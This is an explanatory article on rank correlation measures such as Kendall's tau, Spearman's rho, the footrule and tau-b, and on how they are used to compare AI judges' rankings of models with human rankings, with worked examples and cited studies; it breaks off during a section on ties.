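# Rank correlation measures for comparing rankings of AI systems, and how to choose between them

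## What gets ranked, and what it means for two rankings to agree

A rank correlation measure expresses as a number how closely two orderings of the same things agree. By convention it is 1 when the orderings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two best-known measures, Spearman's rho (1904) and Kendall's tau (1938), come from general statistics. People who evaluate AI systems use them to decide whether one way of ranking models can substitute for another.

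A company that wants to rank nine language models can pay people to read pairs of answers and vote for the better one, or it can use another language model as the judge at much lower cost. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether an AI judge would put the models in the same order as people do. They had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see two anonymous answers to their own request and vote for one, so every comparison already had a human vote. Two judges came close to the human ranking, each with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Two more reached 0.67, and the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, reached only 0.17. Han and Kim had predicted that the median would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

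Whether a judge at 0.67 is good enough to replace people depends on what the 0.67 counts, and different measures count different things.

### Who asks the question

An evaluator is anything that scores or compares outputs or models, such as a human rater, an AI judge, an automatic metric or a benchmark. Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator by comparing its scores or rankings with a trusted reference, usually human judgements. When that reference is a ranking, it is called the reference ranking.

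Machine translation has the longest history of such checks. Its main research workshop, WMT, has for well over a decade run a yearly contest in which automatic metrics score translations and the organisers compare those scores with human ones. Reward models, which give an answer a single quality score, need the same check. Developers use them to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in actual use. The scores predicted well how a reward model would do at picking the best of several answers. When a reward model was used for training, success also depended on whether it came from the same family as the model being trained.

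Benchmark builders compare a new benchmark with an established one, which *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls benchmark agreement testing. High agreement can support the claim that a new test measures a familiar ability, or that a smaller version can replace the full one. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) makes the second claim for small versions of text-retrieval benchmarks, and reports a Spearman's rho of 0.973 in one comparison, with no model more than three ranks out of place. A builder who claims to test something new hopes for low agreement. *Benchmark^2* (2026) uses agreement as a measure of quality by averaging the Kendall's tau between a benchmark's ranking and those of its peers in the same field, so a correct ranking would score badly if the peers' rankings were wrong.

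All of these uses assume that the evaluator will be used without human raters once it has passed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) instead combines a small set of human scores with a large set of automatic ones, and rates a metric by the share of human annotation it saves. A metric that is negatively correlated with human judgement can still save annotation, because the human scores correct for it. Agreement may therefore be the wrong thing to measure for someone who plans to keep a few human raters.

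### From scores to an order

Rankings usually have to be computed from judgments of the models' outputs. Some evaluators score each output by itself, and the analyst takes the mean or median score for each model. Others compare two outputs and name a winner. The analyst can then calculate each model's share of wins or fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every model a strength *s* so that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The strengths are chosen to best fit all the verdicts. Han and Kim used Bradley–Terry. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order. If the two verdicts didn't pick the same model, the result was a tie, worth half a win to each model.

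How scores are combined into a ranking can matter as much as the judge. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score 18 models' answers to one set of instructions, then compared the resulting order with Chatbot Arena's. Spearman's rho was 0.18 when they ranked the models by median score, 0.56 when they used the mean, and 0.88 when they turned the same scores into pairwise wins and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. They found that smaller open models, as judges, give most answers nearly the same score, so averages barely separate the ranked models, while comparing answers input by input preserves the small differences. A low correlation may therefore result from the averaging.

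The main reason to compare rankings rather than scores is that evaluators score on different scales. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges, some of which gave marks from 0 to 100, some a verbal grade converted to 1 to 5, some a probability between 0 and 1, and some a preference from −2 to +2. An 80 on the first scale has no known equivalent on the last. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

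Pearson's correlation, which measures how nearly two sets of scores lie on a straight line, also ignores the choice of units, but it is affected by curvature and outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example of a noisy made-up metric for which adding one extreme point produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, against a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Translation researchers found the same problem in real data, where a few unusually bad systems could inflate a metric's correlation. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), that finding led them towards counting correctly ordered pairs. However, a measure that uses only the order treats a gap of a hundredth of a point the same as a gap of twenty points.

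### Concordant, discordant and tied pairs

Many rank correlations compare models in pairs. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four models make six. *Weighting by Tying* (Henzgen and Hüllermeier, 2023) classifies each pair by multiplying the difference between the two models' scores in one ranking by the difference in the other. If the product is positive, both rankings put the models in the same order and the pair is concordant. If it is negative, the orders are opposite and the pair is discordant. If it is zero, at least one ranking ties the two models.

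It often matters which ranking has the tie, so Deutsch and colleagues keep separate counts. With R for the reference and E for the evaluator, the five counts are:

- $C$, concordant pairs
- $D$, discordant pairs
- $T_R$, pairs tied only in the reference
- $T_E$, pairs tied only in the evaluator
- $T_{RE}$, pairs tied in both

Every pair falls under exactly one of them, so $C + D + T_R + T_E + T_{RE} = n(n-1)/2$.

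Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, win 64, 55, 55 and 38 per cent of their comparisons in a human vote. An AI judge gives them average marks of 8.1, 8.4, 7.2 and 7.2 out of ten.

| Pair | People | AI judge | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | W higher | X higher | discordant |
| W, Y | W higher | W higher | concordant |
| W, Z | W higher | W higher | concordant |
| X, Y | tie | X higher | tied only in the reference |
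| X, Z | X higher | X higher | concordant |
| Y, Z | Y higher | tie | tied only in the evaluator |

So $C = 3$, $D = 1$, $T_R = 1$, $T_E = 1$ and $T_{RE} = 0$. A second judge might differ only in giving X a 7.2 as well. The discordant pair then becomes concordant, X and Y tie in both rankings, and X and Z tie for the judge alone. The counts become $C = 3$, $D = 0$, $T_R = 0$, $T_E = 2$ and $T_{RE} = 1$. The second judge reverses no pairs, but it gives three of the four models the same score. The counts do not settle which judge is better, and measures built on them give different answers.

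### Whole models or single outputs

So far each model has had one score, the average of its scores over all inputs. Comparing models by these averages is called system-level comparison. Item-level comparison is between individual outputs, such as one translation of one sentence.

An evaluator can rank systems well but judge individual outputs badly, or the reverse. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual human votes (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.30), yet it was one of the two judges whose ranking reached a tau of 0.89. Gera and colleagues explain that performance at the system level depends on how the errors are spread over the models. A judge that is often wrong can still put the averages in the right order if it errs equally often for every model, while a judge that makes few mistakes will place one model too high if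 they all favour that model. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that large language models were strong at the system level, but baseline metrics that use a reference translation beat them on single segments.

At the item level there is a further choice. The scores form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each input, and Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways of grouping them:

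- All together: one correlation over every cell of the grid.
- By item: one correlation for each input, across the models that answered it, and then the average over inputs.
- By system: one correlation for each model, across its answers to all inputs, and then the average over models.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two models answer three questions, and each cell gives the human score followed by the evaluator's.

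| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 9 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| Model X | 8 / 9 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 |

People score W above X on every question, and the evaluator scores X above W. Grouped by item, all three pairs are therefore discordant. Grouped by system, all six pairs are concordant, because both the human and evaluator scores fall from question 1 to question 3 for each model. With everything pooled, 12 of the 15 pairs are concordant. The evaluator correctly ranks the questions by how well each model answers them but ranks the models in the wrong order, and only grouping by item or comparing at the system level reveals this error.

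Grouping by item therefore suits choosing between answers to the same question, and it is common. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) follows the rules of a 2026 speech translation contest, which group by source segment and use a separate measure at the system level. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes agreement within each query before averaging. WMT usually grouped by item, but it pooled everything in 2021 and used all three groupings in 2022.

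The choice of grouping changes which metric ranks first. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 metrics by 12 measures, which combine three coefficients with four groupings (the three above and the system level). On a widely used set of summaries, no two measures ranked the metrics the same way, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did. Pooling all the scores and using Pearson's correlation separated the metrics best and gave the most stable rankings. That is a reason to trust this measure's precision, but it would also give the evaluator in the small table a stable and flattering result. Confusingly, the study calls the grouping by system "item level" and the grouping by item "input level".

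### Correlation as distance

A rank distance approaches agreement from the other side. It is zero for identical rankings and grows as they differ. Henzgen and Hüllermeier point out that many rank correlations are rescaled distances:

correlation = 1 − 2 × distance / maximum distance

A distance of zero gives a correlation of 1, half the largest possible distance gives 0, and the largest gives −1. For rankings without ties, using the number of discordant pairs as the distance gives Kendall's tau, and using the sum of squared changes of rank gives Spearman's rho.

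The formula can convert Han and Kim's tau values into numbers of discordant pairs. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the maximum distance is 36. A tau of 0.89 means two discordant pairs, since 1 − 2 × 2/36 = 0.889. A tau of 0.67 means six, and GPT-6 Luna's 0.17 means fifteen, only three fewer than the eighteen that would give a tau of zero.

Distances also make it easier to state what a measure should do. Henzgen and Hüllermeier list conditions that go back to Kemeny and Snell. The distance should be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, and renaming the items should not change it. If two rankings differ only within a block of neighbouring positions, the distance should depend on that block alone. This last condition means that swapping first and second place adds the same distance as swapping eighth and ninth, so anyone who cares mainly about the winner will want a measure that violates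 it.

### What a measure has to settle

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with a ranking of the same models by how well they pick the best of several answers. It reported values of 0.92, 0.57, 0.34 and 0.26 on four measures of agreement between these two rankings. The measures do not all share a scale, and they treat the same disagreements differently.

Two rankings can differ in how far items move between them. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models matched their ranking on real changes with a Spearman's rho of 0.92. Most models moved by one place at most, but Claude Sonnet fell from second to fifth. A measure can count the pairs of models whose order this fall reversed, or it can square the three-place drop, which gives one long move more weight than several short ones.

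Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out every tied pair, so it would be a perfect 1 for the second judge in the four-model example, which failed to separate three models. Other measures would be lower.

Near-ties, where scores differ by too little to matter or to be trusted, are harder to spot because they look like real differences in rank. They partly explain Sonnet's fall, since the models ranked fourth to eighth had real-change scores within 0.2 of one another. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with blinded human votes on 112 pairs of answers. It concluded that a one-point gap on the judge's ten-point scale should not count as a real difference, but that when the gap was two or more points, the judge's preference nearly always matched the human verdict. A plain rank correlation treats gaps of either size the same way.

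When only part of a ranking will be used, it matters where two rankings agree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with medical specialists on which model was best but differed significantly on the other ranks. Those judges might be acceptable to a hospital that will buy one tool, but they should not be to a regulator that needs the whole list. A measure that weights all positions equally does not distinguish agreement at the top from agreement lower down.

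Noise in the evaluator and in the reference also affects the correlation. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With nine models, the correlation alone could not distinguish a biased judge from one that erred at random. Human preferences also vary. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) made pairwise comparisons among five human raters of AI-generated images. Three graduate students largely agreed with one another, while two undergraduates had notably different preferences, some of them closer to those of the AI judges.

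## Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho: swapped pairs or squared moves

Kendall's tau counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order, while Spearman's rho squares each item's change in rank. One AI judge can therefore have a higher tau than another but a lower rho. The formulas below assume that neither ranking has ties. Rankings with ties require an adjusted version of tau, such as tau-b, and average ranks for rho.

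### The two formulas

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced rho in 1904. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated on ranks instead of scores. When no items tie, the calculation reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The sum of squared differences reaches its maximum, $n(n^2-1)/3$, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and rho is then −1.

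Gustav Fechner suggested a measure similar to tau in 1897, for time series. The statistician Maurice Kendall developed the version now in use. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, recommended it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau can be read as the probability that the two rankings agree on the order of a randomly chosen pair of items, minus the probability that they disagree. $D$ is itself the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring items that will turn one ranking into the other.

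Rho is harder to explain. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of ranks explained by a straight-line fit on the other set, but people comparing two leaderboards rarely want to know that. Rho also has a more useful interpretation in terms of pairs, which is easier to see with an example.

### Tau and pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that an evaluator orders as the reference does. Write $N$ for the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so $D = N - C$ and

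$$\tau = \frac{C-(N-C)}{N} = 2\,\frac{C}{N} - 1 = 2 \times \text{pairwise accuracy} - 1$$

Han and Kim's tau values of 0.89, 0.67 and 0.17 therefore correspond to accuracies of 94, 83 and 58 per cent. A judge that guesses will get about half the pairs right, so its tau will be near zero.

Without ties, tau rises linearly with pairwise accuracy, so the two always put evaluators in the same order, even if a researcher calculates both for each question and then averages over the questions. A study without ties that reports both has therefore reported one result on two scales. That result may sound mediocre as a tau of 0.5 but respectable as an accuracy of 75 per cent, and a gain of 0.1 in tau is a gain of only five percentage points in accuracy.

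### An example with eight models

Suppose a human panel ranks eight models, and two AI judges rank the same models. Judge A moves the panel's top model down to fourth place and otherwise keeps the panel's order. Judge B swaps the panel's first model with its second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth.

| Place in the human ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
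| Place given by judge A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Place given by judge B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Eight models form 28 pairs. Judge A drops the top model below three others, which puts three pairs in the wrong order. That model moves three places and the other three move up one place each, so the squared moves add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Judge B puts four pairs in the wrong order, but each of the eight models moves only one place, so the squared moves add up to 8.

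| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squared moves | 12 | 8 |
| Tau | 1 − 2 × 3/28 = 0.79 | 1 − 2 × 4/28 = 0.71 |
| Rho | 1 − 6 × 12/504 = 0.86 | 1 − 6 × 8/504 = 0.90 |

Judge A scores higher on tau and judge B on rho, and the better choice depends on how the ranking will be used. For someone who often needs to know which of two models is better, and who cares about all pairs equally, judge A is better because it orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly, against 24 for judge B. Judge B is better for someone who wants to shortlist two models for closer testing. Both judges put the same wrong model first, but judge B's top two are the panel's top two in reverse order, while judge A's top two leave out the best model.

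The two judges also seem to have different faults. Judge A's ranking would be perfect without one model, so a developer would check whether the judge penalises something about that model's answers, such as their length or format. Judge B separates strong models from weak ones but can't order neighbouring models. A single coefficient doesn't show this difference, so it is useful to list the models that moved furthest beside it.

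Rho can also be calculated from pairs, which makes the comparison with tau more direct. Call the number of places between two models in the reference ranking their gap, so that first and fourth place have a gap of 3. The sum of squared moves is always exactly twice the total gap of the discordant pairs. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, prove the corresponding result for continuous variables. It follows that

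$$\rho = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{total gap of the discordant pairs}}{\text{total gap of all pairs}}$$

For eight models, the gaps of all pairs add up to 84. Judge A has three discordant pairs, with gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so its rho is 1 − 2 × 6/84 = 0.86. Judge B has four discordant pairs, each with a gap of 1, so its rho is 1 − 2 × 4/84 = 0.90.

So rho is tau with each pair weighted by the gap in places between its two models. If a judge puts a pair in the wrong order, tau counts the error the same whether the pair is the best and second-best models or the best and worst. With eight models, rho gives the latter error seven times the weight. That seems sensible if places in the ranking are a fair guide to quality, but models three places apart can differ greatly in quality or hardly at all.

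### Why rho is usually higher than tau

Both judges in the example have a higher rho than tau, which is the usual pattern. The formula with gaps shows that rho is higher than tau whenever the average gap between discordant pairs is smaller than the average gap over all pairs, which is $(n+1)/3$, or three places for eight models. Discordant pairs usually meet this condition because evaluators mostly confuse models of similar quality, which tend to be neighbours in the ranking.

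Tau can also be higher than rho. If a judge moves the top model of eight to last place and leaves the rest in order, there are seven discordant pairs with an average gap of 4 ranks. Tau is then 0.50 and rho only 0.33. A tau above rho is therefore a sign that some items have moved a long way, and the individual ranks are worth checking.

A standard calculation shows how large the difference typically is. If two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which both are bell-shaped and related by a straight line plus noise, and their Pearson correlation is $r$, then in long rankings

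$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad \rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

| Pearson's r | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Rho stays close to Pearson's correlation, while tau is well below both. For weak correlations, rho is about one and a half times tau. The difference between rho and tau is smaller in short rankings. With eight models, the expected difference is two thirds of the difference shown in the table.

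AI models' scores are often not normally distributed, since a benchmark may have a ceiling or a few very weak entrants. In *Rank and Product-Moment Correlation*, Kendall (1949) studied moderate departures from normality and found that skewness did not affect the expected values of either coefficient for a given $r$, but other departures required corrections. The table is a guide to what to expect and shouldn't be used to convert one coefficient into another.

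Outside the normal case, tau and rho can differ by much more. Daniels proved in 1950 that

$$-1 \le 3\tau - 2\rho \le 1$$

and Durbin and Stuart added a second pair of limits a year later:

$$(1+\tau)^2 \le 2(1+\rho), \qquad (1-\tau)^2 \le 2(1-\rho)$$

Schreyer and colleagues determined exactly which combinations of tau and rho are possible, a question that had been open for about sixty years. They found that the Durbin–Stuart limits are slightly too wide except at isolated points.

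At a tau of 0.5, the inequalities allow a rho anywhere from 0.25 to 0.875, and long rankings can reach both ends. Rho is highest when an evaluator puts four equal tiers in the right order but reverses the items within each tier. It is lowest when an evaluator moves roughly the top 15 per cent of the items, in their original order, to the bottom. Both evaluators order 75 per cent of pairs correctly, so they have the same tau, although most people would want to use the first and discard the second.

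The four tiers resemble what happens in practice when an evaluator can tell strong models from weak ones but not one strong model from another. If the order within each tier is random instead of reversed, the expected tau rises to 0.75 and the expected rho to 0.94. A reader who sees only rho could easily conclude that the evaluator ranks all the models well.

The range is narrower in short rankings but still matters. Four discordant pairs among eight models always give a tau of 0.71. Rho is 0.90 if the four pairs are separate neighbours, as for judge B, and 0.76 if one model falls four places.

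Rho also varies more than tau when rankings are unrelated. Kendall's 1938 paper gave the distribution of tau between a fixed ranking and every possible ranking, so that researchers could judge whether a value might be due to chance. For eight models, the standard deviation over these rankings is 0.29 for tau and 0.38 for rho. A rho of 0.38 is therefore no stronger evidence of agreement than a tau of 0.29.

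A cut-off for one coefficient therefore cannot be used for the other. Suppose a team accepts an AI judge only if its "rank correlation" with people is at least 0.8. Judges A and B both pass if the team calculates rho but fail if it calculates tau. No fixed formula can convert a cut-off for one into a cut-off for the other, because in long rankings a rho of 0.9 can occur with any tau from about 0.56 to 0.93. Whoever sets a cut-off has to name the coefficient and choose the number for that coefficient.

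### Spearman's footrule

The footrule, another of Spearman's measures, adds up the absolute changes of rank instead of squaring them. Sen and colleagues (2011) date it to 1906 and mention uses in genomics and in combining the results of search engines. In the example with eight models, judge A's footrule distance is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 and judge B's is 8. By this measure, as by tau, judge A is closer to the panel.

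That isn't a coincidence, because the footrule is tied closely to the number of discordant pairs. Diaconis and Graham (1977) proved that

$$D \le F \le 2D$$

where $F$ is the footrule distance and $D$ the number of discordant pairs. The upper limit is easy to see. A swap between neighbours moves two items by one place each, so it changes the footrule by at most 2, and $D$ such swaps are enough to turn one ranking into the other. The lower limit takes more work. Diaconis and Graham also proved a stronger version, which *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group* states as $D + E \le F$. Here $E$ is the smallest number of exchanges needed to sort the items when any two of them may change places, whether or not they are neighbours.

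For judge A, $D$ and $E$ are both 3, so the footrule must be 6. For judge B, both are 4, so it must be 8.

Measures that stay within a factor of two of each other can still disagree. If a judge exchanges the first and last of eight models, each moves seven places and the footrule is 14. If it sends the first model to last place and moves the other seven up by one, the footrule is again 14. But the exchange creates 13 discordant pairs and the second error only seven, so tau is 0.07 for the exchange and 0.50 for the second error. Rho is −0.17 for the exchange and 0.33 for the second error. The footrule is the same for both because it counts only the total movement, whether that comes from two long moves or from one long move and seven short ones.

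Rescaling the footrule into a correlation can also mislead. The usual rescaling gives zero when the distance is half its maximum. Two unrelated rankings are that far apart on average under tau and rho, but further apart under the footrule. With eight models, the maximum footrule distance $F$ is 32 and the average over all possible rankings is 21, so the rescaled footrule averages about −0.31 for unrelated rankings, and zero does not mean "no relation". Dividing by the average distance instead, as in $1 - F/21$, gives unrelated rankings an average of zero, but a complete reversal no longer gives −1.

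### Conditions for a distance between rankings

Kemeny and Snell tried to settle the choice among several reasonable distances by listing the conditions a distance should meet. Henzgen and Hüllermeier give these conditions as four axioms. Three are already described: the distance is a metric (so a detour through a third ranking is never shorter than the direct route), renaming the items doesn't change it, and it depends only on the block of places where the rankings differ. The fourth sets the smallest distance between two different rankings at 1.

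The number of discordant pairs satisfies all four, but the sum of squared moves violates the triangle inequality. For example, if three models are ranked X, Y, Z, swapping X and Y gives Y, X, Z, a distance of 2. Swapping X and Z then gives Y, Z, X, a distance of another 2. The two steps add up to 4, but the direct distance from X, Y, Z to Y, Z, X is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

This is a weak argument for tau, because other distances also satisfy the four axioms as listed. One is the square root of half the sum of squared moves. It orders the judges the same way rho does, since halving and taking the square root never change which of two judges is closer to the reference. Half the footrule also satisfies the axioms.

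Kemeny and Snell's original version has a stricter axiom about detours, and it does single out one distance. A ranking lies between two others if, for every pair of items, it agrees with at least one of them on the order. The axiom requires the distances from the middle ranking to the other two to add up to the direct distance between those two. Half the footrule violates this. The distance from X, Y, Z to its reverse is 2, but going through Y, Z, X, which lies between them, gives 2 + 1 = 3. Only the number of discordant pairs satisfies the axiom, because any ranking can be turned into any other by neighbour swaps that each correct one pair, and every swap must count as a distance of 1.

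How convincing this argument is depends on what the reader already believed. The stricter axiom in effect requires each swapped pair to add the same amount wherever the two items stand. People who prefer rho think distant swaps are worse, so they have no reason to accept that axiom.

### Combining the rankings of several evaluators

The choice of distance can affect the human reference ranking itself, before anyone tests a judge against it. That ranking often combines the rankings of several people, commonly by finding the ranking with the smallest total distance to all of theirs.

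Suppose five people rank three models. Three people rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Only six consensus rankings are possible, so we can check them all.

| Possible consensus | Total discordant pairs | Total squared moves |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | **4** | 12 |
| Y, X, Z | 5 | **10** |
| Y, Z, X | 6 | 18 |
| X, Z, Y | 9 | 22 |
| Z, X, Y | 10 | 30 |
| Z, Y, X | 11 | 28 |

The Kemeny–Young method minimises the number of discordant pairs, which gives the ranking X, Y, Z. Minimising the squared moves gives Y, X, Z, as does the Borda count, which orders items by their average rank (1.6 for Y, 1.8 for X and 2.6 for Z).

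Both results are defensible. Three of the five people prefer X to both Y and Z, so a majority would choose X over either. But the other two put X last, while nobody puts Y lower than second. Kemeny–Young matches the majority preference on each pair as far as possible, and Borda takes account of how far down the minority put X. The footrule gives the same result as Kemeny–Young in this case.

An AI judge that ranks the models X, Y, Z would have a tau of 1 against the Kemeny–Young reference but 0.33 against the Borda reference, even though both references come from the same five people. A tau against a combined ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the method of combination.

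Kemeny–Young also takes more computation than Borda, which needs only averages. In its simplest form, it has to compare every possible order, which is easy for eight models (40,320 orders) but quickly becomes impractical as models are added. Long lists therefore need approximations or more efficient algorithms.

*Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* compared three AI judges with a consensus of human rankings. Five raters ranked the outputs of eight image models for 200 requests, half with text alone and half with input images as well. The study merged their rankings with the Kemeny–Young method and broke ties in the judges' scores at random. Tau-b was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.045 for Qwen2.5-VL. The study calls these correlations weak but the first two significant; the third could easily have been chance. If the consensus had no ties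 either, tau-b is the same as tau, and the judges ordered about 56, 54 and 52 per cent of pairs as people did, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The same study reports agreement among the raters as 0.49, but this is Kendall's W, which measures the agreement of a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1. For rankings without ties, the average rho between pairs of $m$ raters is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which gives 0.36 for five raters and a W of 0.49. Comparing 0.49 with 0.117 therefore exaggerates how much more the raters agree with each other than with the best judge, though the difference is still considerable.

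AI judges' rankings can be combined in the same way. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank all six models' answers to each question, then combined the six rankings by several voting methods. They compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena and recommended Kemeny–Young as the closest to human preferences. On their set of general questions, however, the winner depended on the coefficient. With Pearson's correlation of the rankings, which equals Spearman's rho when there are no ties, Kemeny–Young had the best average, 0.367 against 0.313 for Dodgson's voting method. With Kendall's tau, Dodgson's method came first with 0.370 and Kemeny–Young second with 0.362. Borda was behind Kemeny–Young on both.

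The difference of 0.008 in tau is tiny beside a standard deviation of about 0.35 across questions, so it doesn't show that Dodgson's method is better. These questions give little evidence for any single best method. Kemeny–Young does relatively better on rho, even though it minimises the distance that tau is based on. This is possible because it minimises the distance to the six judges' rankings, and the ranking closest to those isn't necessarily the closest, by the same measure, to Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from people.

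### When accuracy and correlation pick different judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares accuracy, rho and tau-b on the same judges. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, tests how well AI judges assess long texts such as research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. The texts average more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested eight judges, counting one model with and without its thinking mode as two. They ran each judge unaided, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both, for a total of 32 combinations.

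The combination with the best accuracy did not have the best correlations:

| Judge | Average accuracy | Average rho | Average tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max with reference material | **0.674** | 0.549 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off, with a rubric | 0.559 | **0.565** | **0.467** |

Part of the difference might arise because the averages cover different tasks, since correlations are available for only four of the seven accuracy columns. But on those four alone, Qwen3-Max still leads on accuracy, by 0.675 to 0.577.

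The study suggests that a judge can preserve the relative order of answers well without being the strongest at pairwise decisions. Without ties this would be impossible for tau, which is then just pairwise accuracy on another scale. Something other than the order of the texts must be affecting the numbers, and the results for scientific surveys suggest what it is. In this task a judge ranks four surveys on each of 41 topics, and experts have ranked the same surveys by structure and by content. For structure, Qwen3-Max with reference material has an accuracy of 0.821, which implies a tau of 2 × 0.821 − 1 = 0.642, close to the reported tau-b of 0.641. Qwen3-32B with a rubric has an accuracy of 0.602, which implies a tau of 0.203, but its reported tau-b is 0.669.

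Ties would produce such a discrepancy. LongJudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge's verdict matches the reference exactly, so giving two surveys the same score is an error when the experts ranked one higher. Tau-b penalizes such a tie much less. Failed verdicts could also contribute. Four surveys together run to about 115,000 tokens, which may be more than a smaller model can handle, and the study counts failed verdicts as errors when computing accuracy. If the correlations leave out topics without a verdict, a judge that often fails will look better on them than on accuracy.

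Rho and tau-b mostly agree in this study, but they order some of the 32 combinations differently. Qwen3-32B with thinking off and reference material ranks third by tau-b and fifth by rho, while Qwen3-Max with reference material ranks fourth by tau-b and third by rho. The margins are between 0.01 and 0.02, so a few different verdicts might reverse the order.

LongJudgeBench recommends accuracy as the main measure, with rho and tau-b as supplements, because the correlations don't suit every task in the benchmark. For example, a task with only two candidates has a single pair to compare. That is a good practical reason, but using accuracy as the main measure also determines how much a tie lowers the score. On this benchmark, the choice moves Qwen3-32B with a rubric from first place to well down the list.

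## Ties: how tau-b, gamma and pairwise accuracy treat equal scores

Two items tie when an evaluator gives them the same score. Whole models seldom tie, because their scores are averages over many inputs, but at the item level ties can make up more than half of all pairs. Gamma leaves out every tied pair. Tau-b keeps pairs tied in only one of the two rankings, and these pull its value towards zero. The measure acc_eq, a form of pairwise accuracy, counts a tie as correct if the reference also ties that pair. In a reanalysis of translation metrics, one AI judge came first, sixth or fifteenth out of 18 depending on the measure.

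### Why ties are common

AI judges tend to use few of the possible marks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 marked answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different marks, and 66.5 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1 per cent under the reference scores. If GPT-5 had used 20 marks equally often, about 5 per cent of pairs would have tied, so most of its marks must have fallen on a few values.

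GPT-4 also gave many translations equal scores when it was used as a judge. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked it for scores from 0 to 100, a method they called GEMBA. Without a human translation to compare against, it gave 60.6 per cent of the translations a score of 95. But no two translation systems had the same average score, and GEMBA ordered the systems more accurately than any metric in the 2022 WMT contest.

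Some scales have few levels by design. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) used marks of 0, 1 and 2 for most of its criteria, because "inadequate", "acceptable" and "excellent" have clear meanings and leave raters less room for interpretation. But with only three levels, at least a third of pairs tie in any long list.

Ties also arise because good outputs share the top score. The human reference in the 2022 WMT contest came from professional translators who marked each error in a translation, and the score was a weighted count of the errors. Any two translations without errors therefore tied. Deutsch and colleagues counted how often this happened among translations of the same segment:

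| Language pair | Pairs tied in the human scores | Pairs in which both translations were error-free |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 53% | 40% |
| Chinese to English | 42% | 32% |
| English to Russian | 44% | 29% |

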